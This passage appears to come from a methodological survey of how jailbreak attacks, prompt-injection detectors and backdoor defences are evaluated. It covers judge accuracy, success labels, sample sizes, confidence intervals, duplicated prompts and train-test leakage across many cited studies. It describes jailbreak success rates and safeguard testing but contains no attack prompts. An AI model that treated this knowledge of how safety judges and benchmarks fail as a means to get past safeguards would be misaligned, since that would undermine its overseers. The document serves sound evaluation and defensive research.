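Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, applied the second standard to four existing datasets. They took 245 step-by-step answers that the datasets recorded as successful jailbreaks. A language model split each answer into steps, checked every step through web searches, checked whether the order was workable and scored the answer from 0 to 1. Answers that scored 0.25 or less no longer counted as successes.

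| Dataset | Recorded successes examined | Share reclassified as failures |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |

Wu and colleagues caution that these shares measure disagreement with the original labels, since nobody independently established which labels were right. Their method also makes mistakes. Of 154 answers that models had deliberately written to look harmful but be wrong, it counted 42.2% as successes, compared with 57% to 96% for five other automatic methods. The reclassified shares could therefore be too low, or too high if the searches failed to confirm correct steps.

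The appropriate standard depends on the threat model. If a developer wants a model to refuse certain requests outright, even a wrong answer is a failure of the safeguard. Wu and colleagues accept this and offer their method as an addition to tests of refusal. If a dataset records only "success", readers cannot tell which standard was used.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the more inclusive standard, counting an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions would fail in practice. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%.

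Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from such false alarms, because an attack usually counts as successful on a request once the judge flags a single answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a thousand independent harmless answers. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. The correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the answers the judge had passed, some of which may have been harmful.

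The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labelled answers and found them barely better than chance. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results from six judges on two sets of human-labelled request-answer pairs. On the 400 pairs in JailbreakQR, the JADES judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successful. StrongReject agreed 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's judge 88.3%.

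Both studies tested HarmBench's judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on answers to undisguised requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model. The gap between the studies is probably due to the choice of cases. Every harmless answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had already been mislabelled by one judge, whereas JailbreakQR includes plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Neither study measures the judge's accuracy in general, so a researcher who wants to use it should test it on a random sample of answers from the new experiment.

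Mu's second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 answers without refusals, and people counted 73 of them as successes. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 answers. Mu's figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and wrongly flagged 30 failures. It would therefore give a success rate of 25.8%, close to the human figure of 22.1%, although more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. The rates are close because the missed successes partly offset the wrongly flagged failures, which may not happen for a defence that changes the style of a model's answers.

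JADES ranked first of the six judges on both sets. Mu points out that the developers of two of these judges, JADES and JailMeter, created JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva respectively. The ranking also depends on the language model that runs the judge. Mu used an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash on 262 JailbreakQR answers, excluding partial successes, and found StrongReject the most accurate (92.0%) and JADES the least accurate (81.3%).

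### A procedure for sampling and labelling

Researchers should first write down which cases the robustness claim is meant to cover, then draw hostile and harmless cases from the same sources wherever possible. If the sources differ, researchers should report results for each source and inspect which features the detector relies on. To check labels, they need a random sample that includes both answers the judge passed and answers it flagged.

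**2. Blind relabelling.** A second group should label the sample without seeing the first labels or the automatic verdicts. The reviewers for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this for 84 answers on which an automatic judge and the first human label disagreed. They changed 16 of the 74 labels where the judge had apparently missed a jailbreak, and 2 of the 10 where it had apparently raised a false alarm. Because they reviewed only disagreements, any change had to favour the judge. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements would also reveal mistakes shared by the judge and the first labeller.

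**3. Report the agreement between annotators.** Raw percentages can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each mark 10% of answers as harmful at random, they will agree on 82% of answers by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In this example, two annotators who agreed on 90% of answers would have an alpha of only about 0.44 (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18). The three annotators of JailbreakQR reached 0.823, and Arp and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as reliable. The report should also state how many items the figure covers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives an agreement of 0.88 on the final judgement, but that figure covers only an initial sample of 40 answers, and a single person labelled most of the rest.

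Disputed items should be published. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, because removing them makes the test easier. The first EMBER and EMBER2024 both leave them out. There can be many such cases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models failed to agree on 12,327 of 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, and the researchers sent those to people. The other 20,133 also need spot checks, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

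Researchers can keep disputed items in the test and calculate the attack success rate twice, counting every disputed item first as a failed attack and then as a successful one. If an attack clearly succeeds on 100 of 1,000 requests and annotators disagree about another 50, the rate lies between 10% and 15%. If researchers also publish each annotator's verdict, with an identifier in place of any text too dangerous to release, others can recalculate the rate using their own definition of success.

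## Deciding how many examples are enough

Even with well-chosen cases and correct labels, a score depends partly on which examples ended up in the test set. A second sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. This variation is called sampling error, and researchers can calculate its likely size before they run any attacks.

### The margin around a single score

Suppose that a classifier withstands an attack on a share p of all the images that could have entered the test set. Give each test image a 1 if the classifier gets it right under attack and a 0 if it doesn't. These scores average p, and their variance, the average squared distance from p, is:

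> p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured share and the true one:

> standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of measured shares fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, which gives the usual 95% margin. At 70% robust accuracy:

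> 10,000 images: 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000) = 0.9 percentage points
>
> 1,000 images: 2.8 points
>
> 100 images: 9.0 points

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Tests of language models usually use relatively few examples. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) puts the usual size of a safety dataset at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. At an attack success rate of 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 4.4 with 500.

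Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every language-model score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that such error bars are usually too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples. A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. The choice matters more for some scores than for others. It hardly matters for 70 correct answers out of 100, where the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives 61.0% to 79.0% and the Wilson method gives 60.4% to 78.1%.

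The choice of interval formula matters a great deal when the attack success rate is near 0% or 100%. If 2 of 100 attacks succeed, the simple formula gives an impossible range of −0.7% to 4.7%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Most tests of safeguards need them too, because a good safeguard should have an attack success rate near zero.

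### When no attack succeeds

With no successes at all, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved the defence perfect. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

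> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Prompts, none successful | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |

Some published studies use samples as small as those in the top rows. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) compared categories of harm using seven prompts each, and notes that this limits its statistical power. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has ten prompts in each of 44 categories. That balance keeps common categories from dominating the average, but a model with a perfect score in one category could still have a true failure rate of one in four there. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used 50 prompts from AdvBench for most of its main experiments. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark starts from 264 prompts, which would give a bound of 1.1%.

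For rare failures, even the largest of these sets is too small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing 520 independent prompts without a failure. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 for a failure rate of one in 100. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can rule out frequent failures but are orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

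### Comparing two defences on the same examples

Suppose that defence A has a robust accuracy of 70% and defence B 72%, both on the same 1,000 images. Treated as separate samples, their standard errors combine:

> √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000) = 2.0 percentage points

The difference of two points is then about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. This calculation ignores the fact that both defences faced the same images. Some images are easy for both and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the defences apart. The useful images are the discordant ones, which only one defence gets right:

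| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 40 |
| A wrong | 60 | 240 |

If the defences were equally good, the 100 discordant images should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

> chi-square = (60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so B narrowly passes. A common correction for small counts lowers the value to 3.6, which is not significant. Pairing still halves the standard error of the difference, from 2.0 points to 1.0. Separate samples would need about 4,100 images each to achieve the same standard error.

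The gain depends on how often the defences agree. With 160 and 140 discordant images, the scores could still be 72% and 70%, but chi-square would be only 1.3. Readers cannot work out the discordant counts from two published percentages, so researchers should release the result for each example, even when they have to withhold the example itself.

A planned comparison also needs enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a real difference. If B really is two points better and 10% of images are discordant, a test on 1,000 images has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,950 images. Under somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. Detecting changes in rare failures takes more examples. Kaur estimates that, without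 pairing, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, and that a 520-prompt test has 23% power.

*GuidedBench* (2025) resampled its own results and arrived at a lower number, 200 cases. At that size, its 95% intervals for attack success were 6.2 points wide on average, and the gaps between attacks usually exceeded ten points. The same number may be too few for other studies, since a yes-or-no measure with a success rate near 50% would have an interval almost 14 points wide.

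Comparing more defences also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Twenty equally good defences form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair tested, including pairs that the researcher might leave out of the report.

### Repeated prompts

All these formulas assume independent examples. Five paraphrases of one request are not five independent tests, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. For groups of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the standard correction is:

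> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 520 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.6:

> 520 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 520 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 153

At an attack success rate of 30%, the margin grows from 3.9 points to 7.3.

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and many of them repeat each other. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for instructions for making a bomb. One request that appears 24 times can do more damage than its 5% share suggests. If a model treats all 24 alike and the other 496 prompts are independent, the average is only as precise as one from this many prompts:

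> 520² ÷ (24² + 496) ≈ 252

The repetition extends well beyond that request. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured the similarity between AdvBench's prompts and found that over 45% were near-identical at a threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The way AdvBench was made helps explain this. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and had it generate ten more.

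Makers of later benchmarks gave several reasons for replacing these prompts. Souly and colleagues found prompts written by language models to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not reliably forbidden. Their replacement has 313 distinct prompts, with at least 50 in each of six categories. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) objected to duplicates and impossible requests in existing sets, and assembled 100 distinct requests that a model could fulfil for *JailbreakBench*. *HarmBench* (2024) pointed out that an ordinary web search can satisfy some requests. One of its makers searched for ten minutes for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and could satisfy half of them. None of 20 requests from HarmBench's "contextual" group, which come with background material, could be satisfied this way, though by the formula for zero successes, up to 14% of that group might still be.

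Removing repeated prompts reduces precision less than it reduces the number of prompts. Researchers who keep the repeats should treat each group of them as a unit when calculating margins of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage.

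The number of groups can overstate the effective sample size when groups differ in size. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that its 200 harmful queries amounted to 162 distinct ones, and concluded that intervals based on 200 would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11. That factor is correct if each group counts once in the average. If all 200 queries count equally, the largest group, with 12 queries, has 12 times the weight of a group with one. If results within each group also always agree, the effective sample size is only about 82 and the factor is 1.56.

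Several answers to the same prompt also form a group. They reduce the noise from a model's random choice of words, but they add no new requests. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Of 328 prompts, four produced an answer judged worse than a fixed refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. The developers sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the rate per answer, which matters more to users, is unknown.

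### Low false-positive rates

Harmless test sets often need to be larger than hostile ones, because an acceptable false-positive rate is so low. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point:

> n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,500 harmless inputs

Such a test would produce only about 15 false alarms. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 15,000 inputs.

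The harmless half of JailbreakBench contains 100 prompts, each on the same topic as a harmful one. These prompts can reveal whether a filter blocks whole topics, but a filter with a 1% false-positive rate on such prompts has a 37% chance of flagging none of them. EMBER2024's 303,000 harmless test files, if independent, would be enough to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.04 percentage points.

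Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, set a detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs across 16 public datasets combined. They mark any dataset with fewer than 200 items as small. This warning is useful, but the cutoff is low for checking a 1% false-alarm rate, since 200 harmless items would produce only about two false alarms.

### The attack that nobody tried

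A margin of 0.9 points around a robust accuracy of 70% covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, with the attack held fixed. A stronger attack could lower the score by far more, and testing the original attack on a million images would not reveal this.

Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred or thousand random samples are enough to estimate a system's average behaviour, but an attacker looks for the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a determined attacker may find it directly. To show that a defence works, researchers would have to show that no attack can defeat it, and they can support that claim only by trying hard to defeat it and failing.

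In Hong and colleagues' GPT-5.2 results, the best attack succeeded 37 percentage points more often than the average one, while sampling error at the best attack's success rate is only about ten points either way with 100 requests. A stronger attack could still exceed the best attack's rate. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed on an undefended model and then reused on a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

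Kaur proposes measuring the strength of the attack procedure as well as the number of trials. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model as an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 refusals in a row to distinguish equally well between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and estimating real rates requires reference models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. The team's work counts as a single trial, even if it sends 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

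More data does not correct a faulty judge either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an "attack" that submits each request several times, unchanged. Its measured success rate was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 50% using a language-model judge, and 42% in an informal manual review. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that comparisons can mislead even under identical conditions if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

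### How many datasets, and how many runs

Testing a defence on more images from one dataset also does little to show how it performs on another. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger. Most of the papers tested a defence on three datasets, and few used more than six. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet.

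Three datasets are very few for a general claim. Even if researchers had drawn them at random from all relevant datasets, success on all three would be compatible with failure on up to 63% of the rest, by the formula for zero successes applied to zero failures. Because researchers choose datasets for convenience, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

When Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences, the results changed with the dataset. On ImageNet, only Metasift kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or less while preserving useful accuracy, between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Metasift left the model only about 12% accurate. NAD, one of the best defences on CIFAR-100, severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed these differences. They recommend choosing datasets of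 varied difficulty rather than simply adding more datasets.

Random choices during training are another source of variation. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. The margin of error for a single trained model leaves out this variation, so Abad and colleagues advise reporting the average and spread over several runs.

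Few studies report repeated runs in at least one neighbouring field. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to June 2026, covers defences built with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of models trained against each other. Only 6.9% of 231 experimental studies reported repeated runs. In the others, readers cannot tell how much of an improvement came from the defence rather than from a lucky run.

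## Keeping test data apart from training data

A score shows how a defence handles new inputs only if the test examples are new to it. If the training data contained some of them, or close copies, the score partly measures memory, and a larger test set of the same kind does not correct this. Suppose that a share k of the test examples leaked into training:

> measured score = (1 − k) × score on new examples + k × score on leaked examples

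The measured score therefore rises in a straight line with k. Evertz and colleagues found almost exactly this in a controlled experiment published in December 2025. They trained a model called CodeT5+ to recognise security flaws in source code, using three public datasets, and set aside 20% of each for testing. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the test set to the training data. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

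> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Leaking 20% of the test set into the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The task was vulnerability detection without an adversary, so the size of this increase can't be applied directly to claims about robustness.

Robust accuracy may well be more sensitive to leakage than ordinary accuracy. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 87% of test images correctly without an attack and 46% under attack. On its training images, it scored nearly 100% even under attack. If leaked test images behave like training images, each 1% of the test set that leaks adds about 0.13 percentage points to ordinary accuracy but 0.54 to robust accuracy.

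Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that leakage affected 20 at least in part and probably affected another 27. Only ten of these 47 papers discussed the problem.

Researchers can guard against leakage with six checks, in this order:

1. Compare hashes to find exact copies.
2. Search for near-duplicates.
3. Test on data from a later period than the training data.
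4. Test on data from a source that the training data do not include.
5. Keep all tuning away from the test set.
6. Search the defence's own training data for the benchmark.

Copies need to go first, because a split by time or source separates little if the same items appear on both sides of it.

### Exact copies and near-duplicates

Comparing hashes is fast and raises almost no false alarms, but it misses any copy that differs by even a single byte. For text, researchers can catch copies with trivial differences by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces before hashing. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a study of AI agents that select training data, describes an audit that does this, then breaks each text into every run of eight consecutive words and treats two texts as near-duplicates if their runs overlap by at least 80%.

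Checking for eight-word runs that appear in both the training and test data works for long texts but badly for short ones. A 12-word request contains only five eight-word runs, and all five include the sixth word, so replacing that word reduces the overlap to zero. Many harmful requests in test sets are about this short, so researchers who work with them need shorter runs or a model that compares the meaning of two texts.

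The audit's limits are also permissive. It blocks a training set only when 10% of items match exactly or 20% are near-duplicates, and it issues no warning below 5% exact matches and 10% near-duplicates. By the estimate above, leaking 4% of the test images could add about two points to robust accuracy.

Even a tolerant comparison of pixels may miss copies of an image. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, reported that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 have close copies in the training set. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features to match each test image with the most similar training image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and sorted them into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same photograph with different cropping, colour or scaling), very similar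 pictures and different pictures. The inspection ended after 20 "different" pairs in a row, so it may have missed some copies further down the list.

CIFAR-10 contained no exact duplicates, even under the annotator's definition, which only required pixels to be approximately identical. Checking hashes alone would therefore have found no duplicates.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a close copy in the training set | 286 | 891 |
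| Further duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Error rate on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Error rate on test images with a copy in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error rate on the repaired test set | 5.8% | 29.2% |

The error rates are for one common network, ResNet-110, without an attack. The published shares of 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100 include duplicates within the test set. The shares of test images with a copy in the training set are 2.9% and 8.9%. These shares also depend on how a copy is defined. Recht and colleagues, who built CIFAR-10.1, put the CIFAR-10 share at 8%.

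Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures and published the repaired test sets as ciFAIR. The ranking of six networks stayed the same, except that two nearly tied networks swapped places on CIFAR-10. The rise in error on ciFAIR somewhat overstates the effect of leakage. Removing the duplicates without replacing them would raise ResNet-110's error only to 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on CIFAR-100. Most of the remaining rise comes from the replacements, which were harder than average. ResNet-110 got at least 51 of the 325 new CIFAR-10 images wrong, or 16%. Barz and Denzler accepted only pictures unlike those already in the dataset, which may have favoured unusual ones.

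An adversarial attack changes an item's pixels or words, and so changes its hash. Researchers should therefore compare the original items and keep all altered versions of each one in the same part of the split.

### What near-duplicates do to robust accuracy

Uesato and colleagues provide a rare direct measurement. They tested whether extra unlabeled images could improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and took those images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The extra images were therefore likely to include copies of test images.

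In the first version of their paper, they removed only exact copies. For the later version, they described every image by its GIST features, which summarise the overall layout of a scene, and removed the roughly one million images within a set distance of any CIFAR-10 test image. They then checked random samples by eye for remaining near-duplicates. Robust accuracies in the first version had been roughly 0.5 to 2% higher across all experiments.

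An error of that size could have changed the conclusion of one comparison. With a network of the same design as the best earlier method, TRADES, the extra images raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack from 52.58% to 53.35%, a gain of 0.77 points. TRADES used no extra images, so leakage would have inflated only the score of the network trained with them. With a much deeper network, the gain was 3.72 points, too large for leakage on this scale to explain.

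Test images leaked into training here even though nobody had labelled the extra images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 predicted their labels, and part of the training rewarded the model for giving the same answer before and after a small change to an image. A model can learn to give consistent answers around a test image this way without having its correct label.

Leakage alone may not explain the drop of 0.5 to 2%. A million removed images amount to a hundred for every CIFAR-10 test image, so most were probably similar pictures, not copies. Some may have been useful for training, and removing them could also have lowered the scores.

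Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), working at the same time, avoided the problem in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They added 500,000 images from the same collection and excluded any close to the CIFAR-10 test set. Their classifier reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES. Extra data therefore still helps after close copies are removed, though how much it helps may depend on how thoroughly they are removed.

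### Splitting by time

A deployed detector has to classify inputs that appeared after it was trained. A random split does not test this, because the training and test sets then contain data from the same months, which makes the test easier. EMBER2024's split by weeks avoids this problem. The dates used for splitting should record when an item first appeared, not when researchers downloaded it.

For defences built on language models, the training dates of both the filter and the underlying model matter, because the model may have learned from a much larger and later body of text than the filter's training prompts. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that every modern detector built on a public language model, including their own, had widely indexed injection datasets such as BIPIA in its pretraining data. As future work, they propose testing on attack patterns devised after the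 underlying model's training cut-off, and checking whether detectors do better on datasets that appear more often in public text collections.

Evertz and colleagues also recommend test data from after the cut-off. If a test set spans the cut-off, researchers can compare the scores before and after it. A clear drop suggests leakage, although the later cases may also be harder. (The paper's sentence on this comparison has it the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

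If all the test data predate the cut-off, researchers can check whether the model can recite them. Evertz and colleagues tried this with PrimeVul, a dataset drawn from well-known open-source projects and one of three in their leakage experiment. They gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as success. They then trained one of the models further on 1,000 complete descriptions, in case its safety training was suppressing what it had memorised, and it still recited none.

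They call this strong evidence against leakage, but that claim may be too confident. By the formula for zero successes, 100 failures are compatible with a model being able to recite up to 3% of the dataset. A model may also do better on text from its training data without being able to recite it.

Other tests measure a model's confidence instead of checking its answers. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes one called CoDeC, which gives a model some examples from a dataset and measures how its confidence on other examples from that dataset changes. CoDeC needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each word but no access to its training data. The paper's subtitle names distribution shift and scale as failure modes of such tests, so their results are weaker evidence than a search of the training data.

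### Splitting by source

Test and training data from the same collection may share a format, a writing style or a generating script, even after copies are removed and the data is split by date. A detector can then learn these shared features instead of the attack.

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers shuffle all their data and divide them into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Every source then contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset.

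In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two methods on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. The datasets included AdvBench, HarmBench, BIPIA and harmless sources such as Enron's company emails. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. Fomin tested them with four language models and compared the areas under the ROC curve.

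Ordinary cross-validation gave an area under the ROC curve 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leave-one-dataset-out testing, although the printed areas for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. This means the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

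Official test splits did not solve the problem. Six of the datasets came with a test set of their own, and the Llama-based classifier scored as well on these as in cross-validation:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
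| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate. The gaps also vary too much for a standard correction. Accuracy fell by 25 points on one dataset and by one point on another, a difference nobody could have predicted from the official test scores.

Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Anything that identifies such a dataset also reveals the label, just as a Google Play web address identified harmless apps in the experiment by Arp and colleagues. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This leak cannot fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points of accuracy across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

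To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin broke the language model's activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept, and examined the 50 that counted most in the classifier's decisions. Each feature has a weight in the classifier, which may shrink when one dataset is missing from training:

> retention = smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

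Fomin classed a feature as a dataset-specific shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the top features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Some of these features may also not be true shortcuts. If only one dataset contains a certain type of attack, a genuine sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

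The shortcuts do not clearly cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama-based classifier, the area under the ROC curve changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources did not close the gap either.

Leaving out a dataset also does not guarantee that the test data are new to the classifier. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts, so copies of a left-out prompt could remain in the training data. Removing them would probably widen the gap. Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any items. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests, and the classifier caught 71.1% of these when one dataset was left out at a time, but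 only 44.6% when both were left out. Researchers who claim that a defence works on new kinds of attack therefore have to leave out whole kinds, not just individual datasets.

### Tuning on the test set

Test data can also influence a defence through its designers' choices. Suppose that a team tries 20 equally good variants of a defence on the same 1,000 test images and reports the best score. If the true robust accuracy is 70%, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

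> 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

Scores on the same images tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the excess. If pairing halves the standard error of a difference, as in the earlier comparison of two defences, the excess also halves, to about 1.4 points. That excess reflects no real improvement by the team, but it is still larger than many published improvements.

The remedy is to make such choices on a separate validation set. CIFAR-10 does not have one, so Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 of its 50,000 training images and used them to adjust their training schedule.

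A detector's threshold should also be chosen without using the test data. If researchers choose a new threshold for each test set, they give the detector information that a user would not have. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, instead set one threshold for each of three prompt-injection detectors, so that each wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other datasets with different kinds of attack, where the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the attack. A search found no near-duplicates between the sources, so shared examples cannot explain the good results. The thresholds are uncertain, however, because 1% of the 399 harmless prompts is only about four.

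An attack on an image, unlike model training, may use the test image and its correct label, because robust accuracy counts an image as an error if any permitted change makes the model misclassify it. But if researchers claim that a single piece of text will disable a chatbot's safeguards on new requests, they have to test it on requests they didn't use to find it.

### Searching the training data for the benchmark

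The most direct check is to search a defence's training data for the benchmark's test examples. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a filter for prompts to language models, did this after training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in one benchmark, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data. Removing 199 exact matches from the test changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. This suggests that the exact matches had little effect on the score, but the audit had found roughly 420 overlapping prompts, so many others probably remained in the test.

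Searching for matching text also misses translations. The same audit found an overlap of 27.1% with a Russian benchmark for prompt injection but 0.07% with its counterpart, which contains the same items in English. A low overlap therefore shows only that the training data contain few copies that the search can find.

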